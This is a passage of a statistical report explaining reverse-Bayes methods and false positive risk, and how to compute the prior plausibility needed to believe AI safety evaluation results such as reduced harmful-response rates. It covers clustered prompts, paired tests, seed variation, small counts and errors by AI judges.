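# How plausible must an AI safety improvement be beforehand for its positive result to be believed? Reverse-Bayes thresholds for alignment claims

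## What a positive result leaves unanswered, and the idea of reversing Bayes' theorem

Reverse-Bayes analysis is a statistical method for calculating how probable a claimed effect must have been beforehand to justify the confidence a reader would like to have in a research finding. Statisticians developed it mainly for clinical trials, but the arithmetic also applies to AI safety research, which produces the same kind of claim. In a typical study, researchers take a language model that sometimes does something harmful, such as helping with a dangerous request or deceiving its user. They change how they train or supervise the model, then count how often the harmful behaviour occurs. If it occurs less often than in a control model without the change, they have a *reported gain*.

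Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses from a control model are harmful, compared with 20 of 1,000 from a model trained with a new technique. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.009, well below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Someone deciding whether to build the technique into a product still needs to know how likely it is that the technique does nothing and the drop from 40 to 20 was luck.

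### What a p-value measures

The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that the technique has no effect, so both models have the same underlying rate of harmful responses and the two counts differ only by chance. The *alternative hypothesis* is that the technique has an effect. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.009 means that if the technique did nothing and the researchers ran their study a thousand times, about nine runs would show a gap at least this large, in either direction.

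The technique is useless by assumption in all of those thousand runs, so the p-value can't be the probability that it is useless. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calls that reading "disastrously wrong", along with the milder-sounding claim that the p-value is the probability that the results occurred by chance. People who misread a p-value in this way want what he calls the *false positive risk*, the probability that there is no real effect, given the positive result observed.

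Working it out also requires the *prior*, which is the probability before the new data that the technique has a real effect, and some account of what the data would look like if the effect were real. The second is needed because a result that is rare under the null hypothesis may be just as rare under the alternative. The simplest such account is the *power* of the test, the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. If the true rates in the invented study were 4% and 2%, a comparison of 1,000 responses from each model would reach significance about three times in four.

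### A thousand imagined techniques

A simple example shows how much the false positive risk can differ from the p-value. It uses proportions that *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) takes from a 1994 paper by Simon on clinical trials. Suppose researchers test 1,000 safety techniques, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing, using the ordinary 5% threshold and studies with 80% power. Of the 100 techniques that work, 80 give a significant result. Of the 900 that do nothing, 5%, or 45, also give one. That makes 125 reported gains, of which 45, or 36%, are false, even though all 125 have a p-value of 0.05 or less and the researchers followed the rules of testing.

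The false positive risk depends heavily on the share of techniques that work, even when the tests, threshold and power stay the same.

| Techniques that work, out of 1,000 | True gains reported | False gains reported | Share of reported gains that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The bottom row corresponds to an extreme example from Colquhoun, a trial that compares a dummy pill with a homeopathic one. About 5% of such trials come out positive, and all of those positives are false.

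The count still understates the false positive risk of a borderline result, because it includes everything at or below 0.05, even the working techniques that scored 0.0001, whereas the reader of a single paper has a single p-value. In the row with 100 working techniques, four or five of the 900 duds will have p-values between 0.045 and 0.05, but little more than one of the working techniques will, because most of those produce much smaller p-values. Nearly four in five of the gains in this range are therefore false. Colquhoun's exact calculation, for an experiment with 16 observations in each group and 78% power, gives a similar figure. With a prior of 0.1, the false positive risk is 76% for a p-value of 0.05, against 36% if one counts every result below the threshold. He argues that the higher figure is the one that applies to a single study. The lower one seems useful only to a reader who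 knows that a result was significant but doesn't have its p-value.

For a p-value of 0.01, close to that of the invented study, his figures are 6% if the effect had an even chance of being real beforehand and 37% if it had a one-in-ten chance. He remarks that real life can only be worse, since these figures assume a single randomised, unbiased experiment that meets all the assumptions of the test.

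The exact percentages also depend on how the alternative hypothesis is modelled. In *A response to critiques*, Colquhoun (2019) concedes that there are infinitely many ways to calculate a false positive risk and that his choice was arbitrary, though he maintains that it is reasonable and simpler than the others. The methods give broadly similar results. For a p-value of 0.05 and an even prior, his gives 26%, while the more elaborate Bayesian methods cited in his 2017 paper give 22% or more (Berger and colleagues) and 17 to 25% (Johnson). The prior has a much larger influence, and it is what readers of a new finding are least likely to have. Spiegelhalter thought 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" for the share of medical treatments under investigation that truly work. The share is much harder to estimate for techniques meant to make a language model less deceptive.

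### The theorem forwards and backwards

The count is really Bayes' theorem done by hand, and the theorem is easiest to handle in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Write H₁ for the alternative hypothesis and H₀ for the null. In its usual form the theorem gives P(H₁ | data) as P(data | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(data), and there is a matching expression for H₀. Dividing the first by the second makes P(data) cancel, which leaves

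P(H₁ | data) / P(H₀ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The *posterior odds* are the odds after the data, and the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. (If a hypothesis covers a range of possible effect sizes, the calculation averages over the range, and statisticians call the ratio a *Bayes factor*.) In the earlier count, the prior odds were 1 to 9. A significant result had probability 0.80 if the technique worked and 0.05 if it did not, a ratio of 16. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 16 to 9, so the probability that the technique works is 64% and the false positive risk is 36%, as before.

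The ratio is only the experiment's contribution, so a conclusion also requires the prior. Colquhoun illustrates this with an artificial courtroom case in which the odds of guilt before the evidence are 1 in 1,000. The evidence is 250 times more probable if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent. Multiplying the prior odds by 250 gives odds of 0.25, so the suspect is four times as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though a ratio of 250 sounds like proof beyond reasonable doubt.

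So the prior matters, but often nobody can supply one. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, call this the "Problem of Priors". The background evidence may be controversial or absent. They review methods that get around this problem by rearranging Bayes' theorem.

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

To reverse Bayes' theorem, the reader chooses the posterior odds, meaning how sure they want to be at the end, and calculates the prior odds needed to reach them. In the thousand-technique count, a reader who wants a false positive risk of 5% wants posterior odds of 19 to 1, and so needs prior odds of 19/16, slightly better than even. Nobody has to declare a prior, and people can at least give reasons why a prior of that size is or isn't believable for the technique in question.

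I. J. Good, the statistician who first proposed reversing Bayes' theorem, held that the theorem has no direction in time because it only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. On this view, computing a "prior" after seeing the data is not a contradiction, though it may look like one. Spiegelhalter quotes David Cox making a similar point, that "prior" refers to an assessment of what the evidence would have been without the data, which is an imaginary situation once the data are in. Cox also saw "considerable dangers" in making that assessment after seeing the data. Some statisticians go further and call the reversal cheating, a charge that matters most where people dispute the priors.

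### Good's guesser

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1950. Held and colleagues think the book contains perhaps the first reverse-Bayes calculation in print. Good applied it to extra-sensory perception (ESP), a subject on which believers and sceptics were never going to agree on a prior.

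A person guesses *n* random digits, each from 0 to 9, and gets them all right. If ESP exists and works perfectly, the probability of this is 1. If ESP does not exist, each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so the probability is (1/10)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10ⁿ, and each further correct digit multiplies the odds in favour of ESP by ten.

A run of 20 correct guesses gives a ratio of 10²⁰, so the posterior odds on ESP exceed 1 for anybody whose prior odds were above 10⁻²⁰. A sceptic who still thinks ESP more likely false than true must have started with odds below one in a hundred billion billion, and must be ready to defend a number that small. Three correct guesses give a ratio of only 1,000. Anybody who started with odds below 1 in 1,000 can still reject ESP, and a believer who wants those three guesses to settle the matter has to justify having started higher.

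The experiment can be purely imaginary, and Good called this procedure the *device of imaginary results*. If a woman says that 20 correct digits would persuade her that ESP probably exists, her answer implies prior odds above 10⁻²⁰. If she adds that three correct digits would not persuade her, her prior odds are below 10⁻³. This interval spans seventeen powers of ten, but she may have believed that she had no number at all, and further questions, such as whether ten digits would persuade her, will narrow it. E. T. Jaynes, another prominent advocate of Bayesian methods, recommended the device for cases where what one knows seems at first too vague to yield a probability.

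The example is simpler than anything in real research. Its ESP hypothesis predicts a perfect score, whereas a claim that psychics guess right 12% of the time would give a quite different ratio. The ratio also compares ESP only with luck. Suppose a reader gives ESP one chance in a trillion and gives one chance in a million to the possibility that the guesser had seen the list. Both explanations predict 20 correct digits. After the run, the reader can rule out luck, but should think it a million times more likely that the guesser had seen the list than that ESP is real. The same problem arises in safety studies, for instance when an automated grader overlooks the particular way the retrained model misbehaves.

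### Two reversals and who devised them

Held and colleagues say the idea's potential remained largely unexplored despite support from both Good and Jaynes. Robert Matthews applied it to clinical trials in papers published in 2001. As Spiegelhalter describes the method, Matthews worked backwards from a trial's result to a sceptical prior, a bell curve of possible effect sizes centred on zero. The curve is just narrow enough that combining it with the data no longer rules out "no effect". If it would be reasonable to be that sceptical, the trial should not be considered convincing.

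StatPages' *Bayesian Credibility Analysis*, an online calculator for the method, works through a 1992 trial in Scotland that gave patients with suspected heart attacks the drug anistreplase early. Their odds of dying within three months were 0.47 times those of the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.97. The result was significant because the interval excluded 1, the value for no effect. Matthews' calculation gives a critical odds ratio of 0.087, so the finding is credible only if existing knowledge makes it plausible that the drug could cut the odds of death by more than nine-tenths. Two statisticians who reviewed what was known at the time had judged anything below 0.4 implausible. The finding was therefore not credible despite being significant, and according to StatPages later experience supported this conclusion.

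The output of this procedure, 0.087, is an effect size. *Beyond 'significance'* (Matthews, 2018) credits Good with the reversal and extends the procedure into a general method called *Analysis of Credibility*. The output is still a range of prior effect sizes, and Matthews calls the edge of that range the scepticism limit.

In 2013 Leonhard Held, a biostatistician in Zurich, asked how probable a real effect must be beforehand for the false positive risk to equal the p-value, as many researchers suppose it does. As Held and colleagues state the result, for a p-value under 0.05 the probability of no effect must have been at most 15.2% before the study. The treatment must therefore already have had at least about an 85% chance of working. In 2017 Colquhoun instead fixed the false positive risk at a chosen level, such as 5%, and solved for the prior. For a p-value close to 0.05 in his standard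 experiment, the prior probability of a real effect must be 87%. Held and colleagues base their own derivation for a 5% risk on an example that Berger and Sellke published in 1987.

Colquhoun credits Matthews with "an ingenious way round the problem" and mentions that Held made similar proposals. This is generous to Matthews and slightly misleading. Matthews revived the practice of using Bayes' theorem in reverse, but the calculation Colquhoun describes (choose an acceptable false positive risk, then compute the prior probability it needs) is the kind developed by Held and Colquhoun himself. It is also the kind that has been applied closest to AI safety. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) starts from Colquhoun's form of the theorem and applies the calculation to experiments on how people behave around computer security.

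This report uses both versions because they require different knowledge. To judge a required prior, a reader needs some idea of how often techniques of this sort work at all, whereas judging a range of prior effect sizes requires some idea of how much they achieve when they do work. A reader can be nearly certain that a change in training does something and still doubt that it could halve the rate of harmful responses.

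## Recovering the strength of the evidence from a published report

Both versions of the reversal start from the strength of the new data, which readers of a safety paper often have to work out themselves. The calculations need an estimate of the effect, a p-value and a *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate would typically differ from the true value if the researchers repeated the study. Many papers instead print two percentages and a sample size. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

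### From two counts to a p-value

The running example is the invented study, in which the control model gave 40 harmful responses in 1,000 and the retrained model gave 20 in 1,000. We assume for now that each model answered 1,000 different prompts once, so the responses are independent of one another.

The odds of a harmful response are 40/960 for the control model and 20/980 for the retrained one. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.04, whose natural logarithm is 0.714. Statisticians prefer the logarithm because its errors follow a bell curve more closely than those of the ratio itself. Its standard error comes straight from the four counts:

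√(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/20 + 1/980) = 0.278.

The estimate is therefore z = 0.714 / 0.278 = 2.57 standard errors from zero, the value for no effect, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.010. (The 0.009 quoted earlier comes from a test on the difference between the percentages, which uses a slightly different approximation.) Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.714 and converting back gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.18 to 3.52.

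Nearly all of the 0.278 comes from the terms 1/40 and 1/20, so the study's precision depends on its 60 harmful responses and barely on the 1,940 harmless ones. Even a test of 10,000 prompts gives an imprecise estimate if only six responses are harmful.

Reversing the same arithmetic recovers the standard error from a published result. If a paper gives an odds ratio with a 95% interval, the standard error is the difference between the logarithms of the two limits, divided by 3.92. Limits of 1.18 and 3.52 give 0.279, which is right apart from rounding. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports odds ratios with 95% intervals from a model that already allows for repeated answers to the same prompt, so its standard errors can be recovered this way. If a paper gives an effect and an exact p-value, the reader can look up the matching z and divide the effect by it to get the standard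 error.

Bare error bars are harder to use because "±" may mean one standard error, a 95% interval or the spread between training runs, and authors don't always specify which. Calculating the expected standard error can help identify the meaning. For a single rate p from n independent responses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.62 percentage points for a rate of 4% in 1,000. "4.0 ± 0.6" is therefore probably one standard error, and "4.0 ± 1.2" a 95% interval.

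### When many responses share a prompt

Researchers often sample a model repeatedly on each prompt. Suppose the 1,000 responses from each model are 20 samples on each of 50 prompts. Some prompts draw out harmful responses much more readily than others, so a second sample on a prompt partly repeats the information from the first. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Even if ρ is only 0.1, at an average harmful rate of 4% the rates for individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so most prompts almost never produce harm and a few produce it often.

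Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the standard error grows by the square root of 2.9, about 1.7, from 0.278 to 0.473. This makes z 1.51 and p about 0.13. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.81 to 5.16, which includes 1, or no effect. A reader would need a much higher prior to believe the gain, even though the percentages in the abstract would be the same.

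Papers rarely report ρ, although it strongly affects the p-value. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two capability benchmarks and found about 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. These figures suggest how widely ρ could vary, although they come from related problems rather than repeated samples of one prompt. In the running example, a ρ of 0.04 would give a p-value of about 0.05, and a ρ of 0.74 would give about 0.5. A reader without the prompt-by-prompt data should try several values of ρ.

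Qiu also tested the formula. Drawing 100 maths problems from ten templates instead of a hundred raised the standard deviation of a model's score from 2.7 to 9.2 points, about 3.5 times. With ρ estimated from separate pilot questions, the textbook formula predicted an increase of 2.8 times, while a fuller version that allowed for the limited pool of templates predicted 3.5. The textbook formula is good enough for a reader's rough check, though it can be off by a fifth.

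Evan Miller's 2024 paper on adding error bars to evaluations recommended *clustered standard errors*, which researchers compute from the data by adding up how far results in the same group deviate together from the average. The method needs many groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small clustered evaluations and found that clustered intervals missed their intended *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals had 85% coverage with ten templates, 53% with two software repositories and 0% with one repository, which left nothing to resample. Widening the ordinary intervals by a design effect from earlier results restored coverage to 93–98% for these concentrated samples. A reader can do much the same by taking ρ from another paper that used the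 same prompts.

Authors who have the raw data can do better by fitting an explicit statistical model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue for this, partly because such models also estimate how difficult each item is.

### When both models answer the same prompts

The p-value of 0.13 is calculated as if the two models answered separate samples of prompts. If both answered the same 50 prompts, a prompt that is unusually dangerous for one model tends to be dangerous for the other, and much of the variation between prompts cancels out when the models are compared. If the models' underlying rates have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.33 and p to about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.5, p is about 0.07.

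The effect of pairing is easier to see with one response per prompt. Suppose the control and the retrained model answered the same 1,000 prompts, with published harm rates of 4% and 2%. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. At one extreme, every prompt that draws a harmful response from the retrained model also draws one from the control. Then 20 prompts improved, none got worse, and the p-value is about two in a million. At the other extreme, no prompt draws a harmful response from both models. Then 40 prompts improved, 20 got worse, and p is about 0.01, no better than without pairing. Only the prompt-level results can distinguish these cases, which is a good reason for authors to release them.

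In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the typical benefit of pairing across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% have to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired analysis and by 8 points in a paired one. If the researchers also average many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging helps this much because, once the comparison is paired, most of the noise usually comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. Pairing helps less if the new training changes which prompts a model fails on.

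### When the claim is about a training method

All these calculations compare two particular models, but a paper that recommends a training technique makes a claim about models that nobody has trained yet. The *random seed*, a number that determines choices such as the order of the training examples, can change the result of training even when everything else stays the same. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after otherwise identical fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes. The rate of unsafe responses differed between seeds by up to 2.3 percentage points, more than the gain in the running example.

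Suppose the researchers trained three models in each arm. The control models have harmful rates of 3, 4 and 5%, and those trained with the new technique have 1.5, 2 and 2.5%. The averages are still 4% and 2%, but each training run now counts as one observation. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1²/3 + 0.5²/3), or 0.65 points, and the gain of 2 points is 3.1 standard errors. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a *t-test* uses a curve with fatter tails than the bell curve. It gives p of about 0.036.

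Even that figure depends on the assumption that both arms have the same underlying spread, and the version of the test that drops this assumption puts p just above 0.05. Three runs are too few to tell which version is appropriate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, two runs of the same configuration scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the paper's estimates, it would take about 11 runs per arm to detect the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

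If each of the six models gave 1,000 independent responses, pooling them would give 120 harmful responses in 3,000 against 60 in 3,000, with a p-value below 0.00001. This test can show whether these three models are safer on average than the other three. It can't tell a company whether a seventh model would be safer, because it ignores how much models vary from one training run to the next.

The right unit therefore depends on the claim.

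| Claim | What varies if someone repeats the study | Data in the running example | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrained model is safer on prompts of this kind | Prompts and responses | 1,000 prompts per model, one response each | 0.010 |
| The same | Prompts and responses | 50 separate prompts per model, 20 responses each, ρ = 0.1 | 0.13 |
| The retrained model is safer on exactly these prompts | Responses only | The same 50 prompts for both models, 20 responses each, ρ = 0.1 | 0.007 |
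| The technique makes models safer | Training runs | Three runs per arm | 0.036 |

The third row suits cases where the prompts are the whole set of interest, such as a fixed list of requests that a company wants its model to refuse. In most papers the prompts stand for a much larger set, so the row would be misleading. If all six models answered the same 50 prompts, the t-test in the last row doesn't account for variation from the choice of prompts, so a claim that the technique works in general needs many runs and many prompts.

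Published papers often report repeat runs for only one of the methods they compare. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, reports results from three training seeds for its own method but only one for each competing method. Readers can therefore see that the new method is fairly stable, but they can't tell whether a competing method scored poorly by chance.

### Zero and very small counts

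The formulas so far, apart from the t-test's allowance for few runs, depend on the *central limit theorem*, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The failure is most obvious when the observed rate is zero. If a model gives no harmful responses in 100, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, which implies certainty that the model is never harmful. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as one replacement, runs from 0 to 3.7% for these data.

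Safety papers are especially prone to this because a successful technique pushes the count of harmful responses towards zero. Suppose harmful responses fall from 4 in 100 to 0 in 100. The usual formula for the difference between two percentages gives a p-value of 0.04, but only because it assigns no uncertainty to the second arm. *Fisher's exact test*, which counts the possible arrangements of the four harmful responses, gives 0.12. The log odds ratio is infinite, and a common remedy is to add one half to each of the four counts, which makes the odds ratio 9.4, with an interval from 0.5 to 177. Fisher's test errs on the cautious side, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, but the 0.04 is still not a good reason to treat this result as significant.

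They prefer Bayesian intervals that start with every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. In their simulations of a single rate, 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and did worse with fewer, whereas the Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to 95%. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is about 99.5% in the running example. Subtracting this from 1 does not give the false positive risk, because the method's starting assumption gives no weight to the possibility that the technique has exactly zero effect.

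Arawjo's September 2026 paper, which accompanies the software package evalstats, addresses a similar topic with a wider range of methods. He simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items, including many with very high or very low success rates. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for yes-or-no results.

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
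| One rate, central limit theorem | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| One rate, Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Paired difference, bootstrap | 63% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Paired difference, Bayesian | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Paired difference, Bonett–Price | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Arawjo advises strongly against using the *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed data thousands of times, on fewer than 100 items, despite its reputation for working almost anywhere. It only reshuffles the observed data, so if the researchers saw no harmful responses, no resample will contain any. For paired yes-or-no data, he recommends an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price over the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues because it had better worst-case coverage (92% against 89%) and produced fewer false positives, though it has slightly less power. For someone checking a published claim, avoiding the bootstrap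 matters much more than choosing between those two methods.

### Errors by AI judges

The counts themselves may be wrong. Researchers usually have another language model decide which responses are harmful, and this judge makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978:

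true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge in the running example has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for both models. The flagged rates of 4% and 2% then correspond to true rates of about 3.4% and 1.1%. About half of the responses flagged in the retrained model were false alarms, and the technique cut harm by two-thirds, rather than the half calculated from the flagged rates. Random errors that are equally common in both arms mostly make a real gain look smaller. They can't create a gain, because equal true rates would lead to equal flagged rates.

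The correction adds uncertainty because researchers must estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless responses, its false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%. At any value above 2%, the corrected rate for the retrained model is negative. The difference between the two models hardly changes over this range, but the ratio between them varies too much to support the claim that retraining "cut harm by two-thirds". The interval that Lee and colleagues propose includes this uncertainty, but it may be wider than necessary. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the best alternatives reached their intended coverage with intervals about a third as wide as those from the 1978 correction.

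Arawjo favours one of these alternatives, *prediction-powered inference*, which estimates the judge's average error from a random sample of human labels and then removes it. He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That seems too few for rare harms, because at a rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 responses would contain a harmful one less than half the time.

Judges can also err more often on one model's responses than on the other's, a bias that needs its own correction. In a test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), applying one model's error rates to both models made the better one look worse with high confidence. Agreement with human raters does not rule out this bias. Arawjo had six AI judges score 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores showed "substantial" agreement with human raters. Yet the judges' scores differed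 significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores did not (p = 0.47).

### Reports with no uncertainty at all

When a paper reports only percentages, the reader first needs to find the sample size. Rates of 4% and 2% give a p-value of 0.010 if each rate comes from 1,000 responses, but 0.42 if each comes from 100. Without counts, a reader can't work out how strong the evidence is for a statement that a technique "halved harmful responses".

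Once the sample size is known, the four-count formula gives a standard error for independent responses. For paired comparisons, Wang found that on most of the benchmarks he examined, the standard error of the difference between two models was close to √(p(1 − p)/N), the standard error of one model's score alone. In the running example that is 0.62 points, against 0.76 for the unpaired calculation. He suggests using this approximation to judge the likely significance of other people's results. But it is based on capability benchmarks with one answer per question, so for rare harmful behaviour it is safer to calculate both the paired and unpaired figures.

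If the paper repeats prompts, the reader should multiply the standard error by the square root of a plausible design effect. A claim about a training method based on one run per arm also needs an outside estimate of the spread between runs. *Safety for Whom?* cautions against expressing that spread as a percentage of the rate, because small differences look large when the rate is near zero. If similar models elsewhere vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A fall from 4% to 2% then has a p-value of about 0.16, however many responses the researchers collected from each model.

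## Computing the prior probability a result requires

A reader who has recovered a p-value and a standard error from a paper still has to decide how much risk of being wrong to accept. Published examples mostly use a false positive risk of 5%, probably because it resembles the usual significance threshold. But as Colquhoun points out, decisions have to depend on how much harm would come from claiming an effect that isn't there and from missing one that is. The reader can calculate an acceptable risk from those two harms with a little arithmetic.

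### Setting the risk from the costs

Suppose a company is deciding whether to rely on the technique in the running example. If the technique works, relying on it gains the company B, compared with carrying on as before. If the technique does nothing, relying on it costs C, perhaps because the company has dropped another safeguard to make room for it. With a false positive risk of r, the expected gain is

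(1 − r) × B − r × C,

which is positive only when r is below B/(B + C).

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, the company can accept any risk below 50%. The usual 5% limit is suitable when the harm would be 19 times the benefit, and 1% when it would be 99 times. A team deciding whether to spend another week testing the technique loses little if the technique turns out to be useless, so even a risk of 70 or 80% might be acceptable. A company that wants to stop human review of risky responses based on the same result should require a much lower risk.

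The rule is crude because it gives every real effect the same value, although a fall from 4% to 3.9% would be worth far less than a fall to 2%. It is still better than using a false positive risk of 5% for everything. Colquhoun (2018), in *The False Positive Risk*, worries that 5% could become a new "bright line" in place of p = 0.05.

### From the risk to the required prior

A false positive risk (FPR) of 5% corresponds to posterior odds of 19 to 1, and in general the odds are (1 − FPR)/FPR. Reversing Bayes' theorem means dividing these odds by the Bayes factor in favour of the effect. Statisticians often write the Bayes factor the other way up, as BF₀₁, the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. Dividing by one version is the same as multiplying by the other, which gives

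required prior odds = ((1 − FPR)/FPR) × BF₀₁.

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the data are ten times as probable with a real effect as without one, BF₀₁ is 0.1. For a 5% risk, the required prior odds are then 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the required prior probability is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Held and colleagues solve the same equation for the probability of no effect, so subtracting their figures from 1 gives the required prior probability of a real effect.

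At the company's break-even point, (1 − FPR)/FPR equals C/B, so the required prior odds are C/B multiplied by BF₀₁. Doubling the cost of a mistake therefore doubles the prior odds the company needs.

### Colquhoun's fixed alternative

Only BF₀₁ is now missing. Its denominator is the probability of the data if the technique works, which depends on how well it works. Colquhoun therefore chooses a single effect size. In his standard experiment, with 16 observations per group, this effect size is a difference of one standard deviation between the true means.

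In this experiment, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a t statistic of 2.04. The probability of a result very close to 2.04 is proportional to the height of the probability curve at that point, which is 0.290 if the effect is real and 0.0526 if it is not. A two-sided test gives the same p-value at −2.04, where the no-effect curve is just as high and the real-effect curve is almost zero, so Colquhoun counts the no-effect height twice. The likelihood ratio in favour of an effect is 0.290/(2 × 0.0526) = 2.76. Dividing 19 by 2.76 gives prior odds of 6.9, or a required prior of 0.87.

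The table repeats this for smaller p-values. The likelihood ratios and the 5% column are Colquhoun's, and the last column applies the same formula to a 1% risk.

| p-value | Likelihood ratio for a real effect | Required prior, 5% risk | Required prior, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 29 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Colquhoun considers any prior above 0.5 unacceptable without hard evidence. By that standard, even p = 0.01 falls slightly short, because keeping the false positive risk to 5% would require a prior just above 0.5.

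A free web calculator computes the p-value, the false positive risk or the prior from the other two. A researcher can use it before a study to find the p-value the study must reach. For a 5% false positive risk, Colquhoun gives a required p-value of 0.0079 if the prior is 0.5 and 0.00045 if it is 0.1.

The calculator also needs a sample size and an effect size in standard deviations. Longstaff and Colquhoun, in *False positive risk calculations*, advise choosing values that give the same power as the real study. The default of 16 per group and an effect of one standard deviation has a power of 0.78, and 375 per group with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations gives nearly the same answers. Matching the power is convenient for safety studies, which count harmful responses instead of comparing means. The running example had a power of about 0.75, which is close enough to use the default settings,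 and its p-value of 0.010 needs a prior of about 0.55.

The required prior depends on the settings used to calculate it. Colquhoun analysed a study in *Science* which reported that magnetic brain stimulation improved memory, with p = 0.043. With the default settings, he found a required prior of 0.85. When he later entered the study's sample size of eight and its observed effect of 1.1 standard deviations, the figure fell to 0.81. Neither figure makes the result convincing, because nobody had reason to be 80% sure beforehand that the stimulation worked.

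A badly chosen alternative causes a larger error. Increasing the sample in Colquhoun's experiment from 16 to 64 per group raises the power to 0.9999. A real effect of one standard deviation would then nearly always give a tiny p-value, so a p-value of exactly 0.05 is 222 times more probable if there is no effect. With a prior probability of 0.5, the calculator would give a false positive risk of 99.6%. Statisticians call this pattern the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. Colquhoun warns against using an unreasonable power in the calculation.

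Safety researchers can run into a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the researchers in the running example had predicted that their technique would cut harmful responses by a quarter, from 4% to 3%. The observed halving is only about 4.4 times more probable under that prediction than under no effect, so the required prior is 0.81. If they had predicted a halving, the required prior would be 0.58. Few papers contain such a prediction, and a reader who invents one afterwards can change the required prior a lot.

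### Minimum Bayes factors

One way to avoid choosing an effect size is to assume whichever one most favors the claim. The *minimum Bayes factor* is the smallest BF₀₁ that any alternative in a given class can produce. Three versions are in common use, and they differ in what they assume about how large an effect a working technique might have.

The most generous version uses a *simple alternative*, meaning a single effect size, and sets it equal to the effect that the study observed. If z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, this gives

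BF₀₁ = 2 × exp(−z²/2),

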